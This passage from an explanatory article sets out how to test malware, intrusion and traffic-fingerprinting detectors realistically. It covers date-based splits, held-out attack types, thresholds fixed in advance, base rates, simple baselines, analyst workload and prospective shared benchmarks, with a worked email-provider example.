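| 6. Fix the threshold before testing | Tuning on the test data | Data set aside for validation |
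| 7. Compare with a simple baseline | Credit for needless complexity | Very little |
| 8. Charge for labels, delay and retraining | Free and instant labels | Analysts' time |
| 9. Report errors per day and per class | Averages that hide failures | Larger samples of rare classes |
| 10. Run a monitored trial | Differences that nobody foresaw | Months of work and a privacy review |

### The claim and the sample

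Le advises researchers to match a study's design to the decision it should inform, to name the population the result applies to, and to report when the result would not hold. A usable claim might be that an email provider can run a malware detector on Windows attachments for six months without retraining it, with analysts who can check 200 alarms a day. From this claim, researchers can work out how long the test must last, where the files should come from and how many false alarms are tolerable, which they could not do from an F1 score of 0.98 alone.

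The best sample is a random draw from the attachments the provider receives. A researcher who can't get the files can still ask for totals, such as the number of files by type, size and month, and compare them with the dataset's.

Researchers can also check with little effort whether differences between data sources give a detector a shortcut. Tegegn and Rubin (2026), in *The Illusion of Success*, ranked Android apps by file size alone, on test sets in which half the apps were malicious. When both classes came from Google Play, the ranking had an average precision of 51.6%, about the same as guessing. When the malware came from VirusShare, a malware collection, and the harmless apps came from AndroZoo, average precision was 72.3%, so a detector could use file size as a shortcut.

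Taking every app from a single source removes that shortcut, but the results then apply only to that source. *More Is Never Less* (2026), a paper on detectors that resist manipulation, uses Hypercube, a dataset of 224,965 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2024, dated by when they were uploaded. Even for Google Play, the dataset's share of malicious apps is probably too high. It is one in ten, while Tegegn and Rubin put the share among the store's 2.5 million apps below 1%.

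### Dates and unseen attacks

*More Is Never Less* trains on apps from 2021, uses the first half of 2022 for validation and tests on the next 30 months. This follows the main date rule from *TESSERACT*, that training data must predate test data, but results from a single split can still be misleading. Tegegn and Rubin tested six Android detectors on ten overlapping four-year periods, with two years for training and two for testing. The detectors' average F1 score ranged from 65.1% to 93.5%, depending on the period. Each detector beat the others on some measure in at least one split, an example of what Chow and colleagues called "temporal luck".

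Their results also help show how long a detector remains effective. Average recall was 80.3% in the first test year and 67.4% in the second. In the worst period, it fell from 74.9% to 31.1%.

An evaluation that splits data by date still needs to hold out whole classes. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested intrusion detectors on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, first on known attack types and then with each attack type removed from training in turn.

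| Classifier and split | Known attack types detected | Held-out attack types detected |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, random split | 100.0% | 76.2% |
| Random forest, split by date | 99.5% | 69.6% |
| XGBoost, random split | 100.0% | 40.2% |
| XGBoost, split by date | 99.8% | 37.2% |

The date split alone would have made both classifiers look almost perfect. It put the earliest 70% of each attack type in training and the rest in the test, so the classifiers had already seen every type. Keeping some attack types out of training revealed a large weakness, as well as a large difference between two classifiers that had seemed equal.

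The same reasoning applies to sources and sites. If the email provider wants to sell its detector to other companies, it should train it on files from some companies and test it on files from others.

### Thresholds chosen in advance

In the same experiment, the researchers set each model's alarm threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on earlier traffic. On later traffic, the rate was 1.6% for the random forest and 1.4% for XGBoost. If they had chosen the thresholds on the later traffic, they would have reported a rate of 1% and hidden the 40% to 60% increase in false alarms.

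Using test scores to set the detection threshold leaks information, and so does using them to choose among the versions of a neural network saved during training. In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) instead chose the version using validation data that included attacks. They then set the threshold at the highest score of any harmless process in the validation data, and reported results over several training runs so that one lucky run would not decide the comparison.

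Alharbi and Syed published their plan for testing Windows malware detectors before running the test, and they have not yet reported results. The plan uses the final weeks of EMBER2024's training year to set the threshold and the last 12 weeks of the dataset for testing. It also includes a random split of the same files to measure how much a conventional test inflates the score.

Alharbi and Syed's plan leaves out several of the values they promise to fix, including the length of the validation period, the number of files analysts can review each week and the drop in performance that counts as drift. They say they will report these with the results. Until they publish the values in a dated record, readers have to trust that the test scores did not influence the choice.

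### Simple baselines

Guerra and colleagues studied detectors that work on provenance graphs, which record how a computer's processes, files and network connections affect one another. Their baseline was a list of the program names and file paths seen in training, and they treated anything new as suspicious. On four datasets, this baseline matched or beat the selected learned detectors on key measures.

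On Theia, the dataset with more complete and varied records, a new neural network built by Guerra and colleagues ranked and identified attack processes better than the other learned detectors. It had no clear advantage on the other three datasets. A strong baseline result therefore doesn't show that learning is useless, because the dataset may be too poor to reveal the benefit of a better detector.

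Tegegn and Rubin built a deliberately bad Android classifier that looked only at an app's package name, the identifier its developer gives it. Its F1 score averaged about five points below that of Drebin, the best of the six serious detectors, and in one period it beat all six. Malware authors can choose any package name, so nobody should rely on this classifier. Its success shows that even a dataset with matched sources, correct dates and no duplicates can contain shortcuts.

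### Labour, time and rare classes

A realistic evaluation should measure how much expert work a detector requires as well as how accurate it is. A detector that needs experts to label 50 files a day may be a worse purchase than one that needs no labels, even if it scores higher. At ten minutes a file, the labeling takes more than eight hours a day, which is a full-time job. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *Enabling Fair ML Evaluations for Security*, therefore designed their Tesseract software to count the files that experts must relabel and the predictions that a detector withholds for inspection.

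Alharbi and Syed plan to compare never retraining, retraining every four weeks, and retraining when performance falls. In a fair simulation, the last policy can't trigger retraining until the correct labels would have arrived.

Rates also need converting into daily numbers. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026), a paper on attacks that flood industrial networks with traffic, gives this formula:

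false alarms per second = false positive rate × (1 − base rate) × decisions per second

One of the paper's detectors had 99.56% accuracy and a false positive rate of 0.56% on a public dataset. Its test network carried 340 flows per second. At that rate, and with almost no attacks, the detector would raise about 1.9 false alarms per second, or 165,000 a day.

Averages over all files can hide failure on most classes. *AndroTruth* (2025) introduces an Android dataset with labels from technical experts' reports and tests a classifier that names malware families. Trained on data from before 2022 and tested on later data, the classifier named the right family for 75.6% of apps, but its average F1 score, with every family counted equally, was only about 20% at best. It must have done well on a few common families and badly on many others.

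### One detector at an email provider

Suppose the email provider receives 100,000 harmless and 100 malicious files a day, and its detector has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The table compares this detector with one that has a 0.1% false positive rate. In the last column, recall is also lower, because a stricter threshold would probably reduce it.

| Per day | 95% recall, 1% false positives | 95% recall, 0.1% false positives | 80% recall, 0.1% false positives |
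|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files caught | 95 | 95 | 80 |
| Malicious files missed | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Total alarms | 1,095 | 195 | 180 |
| Precision | 8.7% | 48.7% | 44.4% |
| Checking time at ten minutes per alarm | 183 hours | 33 hours | 30 hours |

The original detector would keep about 23 analysts busy, and more than ten of every eleven alarms would be false. In a laboratory test with equal numbers of malicious and harmless files, 99% of its alarms would be correct.

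With the lower false positive rate, the detector would raise 195 alarms a day, just under the limit of 200, and four analysts could nearly keep up. But if drift raised the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.15%, an increase similar in proportion to the one in the intrusion experiment, the detector would raise 245 alarms a day, which is above the limit.

The provider may also be unsure how much malware it receives. If it receives between 20 and 500 malicious files a day, precision ranges from 1.9% to 32% for the original detector and from 16% to 83% for the one with fewer false positives. Both ranges assume 95% recall.

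A short test can't measure recall precisely. If the detector catches 95 of 100 malicious files on one day, its true recall could plausibly be from 89% to 98%. A month at that rate would provide 3,000 malicious files and narrow the range to about one percentage point either side, but only if the files were independent. Attackers often send many copies or close variants of the same program, so the real uncertainty is larger.

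The provider could run the trial with the detector alongside its existing filter, without letting the detector block anything. It should decide beforehand what results would end the trial. Analysts can measure precision by checking the alarms, but recall is much harder to measure. With the lower false positive rate, 99,905 files a day raise no alarm, and five of them are malicious. If analysts checked a random 1,000 of these files every day, they would find a missed malicious file about once every 20 days on average.

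The provider would have to learn about most misses in other ways, such as later antivirus verdicts, reports from infected customers, or known malware that it inserts into the stream. Each of these gives a biased estimate. For example, later verdicts leave out malware that antivirus products never recognise, and inserted malware may be easier to detect than new malware.

A second detector may also miss the files that the first one misses. In the hardest period that Tegegn and Rubin tested, Drebin and another detector, RevealDroid, both misclassified 72.9% of the apps that at least one of them got wrong.

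### The case for closed-world tests

Closed-world tests can isolate a cause of failure that a realistic test would mix with others. *TIF* (2025), which proposes a way to make Android detectors last longer, tests detectors on later malware from families in the training data and, separately, on malware from new families. If a detector fails only on new families, its developer needs to improve how it handles unfamiliar malware. If it also fails on known families, changes within those families are part of the problem.

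*AndroTruth* uses a closed world in the same way. All the families in its later test data also appear in training, yet one classifier's accuracy was only about 3% for the splits at 2020 and 2021. This rules out new families as the cause but doesn't establish what the cause was, which might be a shortage of early training data.

Arp and colleagues accept controlled experiments for studying particular aspects of a method, but also ask for a realistic test whenever possible.

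Closed-world tests are also quick and repeatable. Researchers can run a new classifier on a public dataset in a few hours, whereas Cherubin and colleagues' test on live Tor traffic can't be repeated because they deliberately kept no traces. A fixed dataset also lets researchers compare methods on exactly the same cases. But the ranking may apply only to that dataset, as earlier sections showed with detectors that were tested on different periods or moved to new data. A closed-world test is therefore more useful for finding faults during development than for choosing a product.

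### When a laboratory score is an upper bound

Another argument for closed-world tests is that they give an upper bound on how well an attack can work. If a fingerprinting attack identifies 95% of pages under ideal conditions, it should do no better in practice, so a defender who plans for 95% will be safe. Two conditions have to hold for this to work:

- The laboratory conditions are at least as favourable to the attacker as any real conditions.
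- No attacker has a better method than the one tested.

Laboratory tests often favour the attacker by providing fresh training data, the victim's browser version and cleanly separated page loads. But they can also handicap the attacker, for example by using single page loads when a real attacker could combine several visits to a site, or by not letting the attacker retrain on defended traffic.

The condition about better methods is harder to satisfy because attacks improve. The first attack on Tor had a 3% success rate, while later attacks exceeded 90%, although with fewer pages to tell apart. A designer who had treated 3% as a limit would have left users exposed to the later attacks.

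Laboratory scores therefore call for caution even when they are low. Even a valid upper bound may be of little use, since "at most 95%" is also true of an attack that almost never works. The bound also applies only to the measure tested, so a limit on closed-world accuracy does not limit open-world precision.

When a detector is meant to protect people, a test under favourable conditions can only help a buyer reject it. If a detector has a 1% false positive rate on easy laboratory files, the email provider can rule it out without paying for a trial.

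### Obstacles

Email attachments and browsing records contain private information, so their owners can rarely share them. A company can instead run an outside researcher's detector on its own files and return only the counts. This protects its customers' privacy, but other researchers can't check the labels or check whether the detector relies on shortcuts. On Tor, even collecting the labels could endanger users.

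Base rates are often unknown, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates. It also recommends reporting precision separately for situations with different base rates. For example, a bank might separate callers who request a money transfer from callers who ask for opening hours.

Warning signs can be compared even when the base rate is uncertain. *When Benign Is Unverified* (2026) examined signs of malware in copies of computers' memory. One sign appeared in every malicious sample and in 53.4% of harmless ones. Another appeared in 55.2% of malicious samples but only 3.1% of harmless ones. If 1% of samples were malicious, one in 54 of the first sign's alarms would be correct, compared with 15% of the second's. Dividing the true positive rate by the false positive rate gives 1.9 for the first sign and 17.8 for the second,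 so the second has higher precision at any base rate. Whether it is the better choice depends on how much harm the malware it misses would do.

Antivirus labels are a less independent check than they appear. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* followed the daily verdicts of 65 engines on more than 14,000 files for a year. Requiring a minimum number of detections made labels more stable, but some groups of engines gave strongly correlated verdicts, so four detections may represent fewer than four independent judgements. Picking a few trusted engines by hand did not always work well. Expert reports, such as those behind *AndroTruth*, avoid this dependence but take more work and probably over-represent malware that experts found interesting enough to write about.

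Even a careful trial can't measure how attackers adapt if the detector runs silently, because they have nothing to evade. The provider could let the detector block files for a small share of customers and watch whether recall falls as attackers notice, and would need to keep measuring after full release.

Researchers also have to persuade reviewers. An F1 score of 0.60 from a realistic test looks poor beside a rival's 0.98, even if the rival used a random split and too much malware. Tegegn and Rubin found that cutting the share of malware in the test data from half to a tenth lowered F1 scores by 19.7% on average, so researchers who make their tests more realistic can expect visibly worse scores. Reporting both the conventional and the realistic score on the same data, as Alharbi and Syed plan to do, would let reviewers see why the two differ. Some of the work is easy. In the survey by Arp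 and colleagues, 62% of the authors who replied thought that unsuitable measures were easy to avoid, and 62% thought the same of choosing settings on the test data.

### Shared tests and future data

Recent shared tests make comparisons fairer by giving everyone the same data and rules. Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues organised an Android malware competition for a machine learning security conference in April 2025. *ELSA Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*, a notice from the European AI research network ELLIS, lists three tracks, which tested resistance to changes in an app's extracted features, resistance to changes in the app itself, and performance as apps changed over time. *DeepTrust* (2025), which describes a detector tested on this benchmark, reports that the rules limited the false positive rate to 1%.

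The competition's entrants downloaded the datasets, including the test data, ran the organisers' code themselves and submitted the results. This makes the work easy to check, but the organisers had to trust entrants not to adjust their detectors after seeing the scores.

Ponte and colleagues publish the code and results of EXE-Bench, their comparison of Windows detectors. Its overall ranking weights its four criteria equally, but when they left out speed, one detector rose from 22nd place to 4th. A buyer with fast computers should therefore look at the separate scores, or use the project's online dashboard to change the weights.

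Any public test set becomes less useful as researchers repeatedly tune their methods to it and as its files age. Tegegn and Rubin call for shared datasets with continuous updates, but keeping a dataset current is difficult. When they collected their data in 2025, AndroZoo had fewer than 100 distinct malicious apps for each year from 2024 onwards, too few for them to include.

Shared software can enforce the rules about dates. McFadden et al. describe the Tesseract code as a pipeline that divides a dataset into training, validation and dated test periods, so researchers don't have to write the date checks themselves. The software can't stop someone from running the test many times and reporting the best result.

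A prospective test would prevent this, because its test files would not exist when researchers finished their detectors. An organiser could run one as follows:

1. Entrants submit their finished detectors, including the alarm thresholds, by 1 January.
2. The organiser collects new files from January to March, with a random sample of harmless ones.
3. The organiser waits until the end of June, so that even the newest files have had three months to receive reliable labels.
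4. The organiser runs every detector once and publishes all the results, including the number of alarms per day.

Entrants could not train on the test files or use them to choose a threshold. They would wait six months for a score, and some would have replaced their detectors by then. The organiser would also need a source of files like those the detectors would meet in use, since a later sample from VirusTotal would still not represent one company's email.
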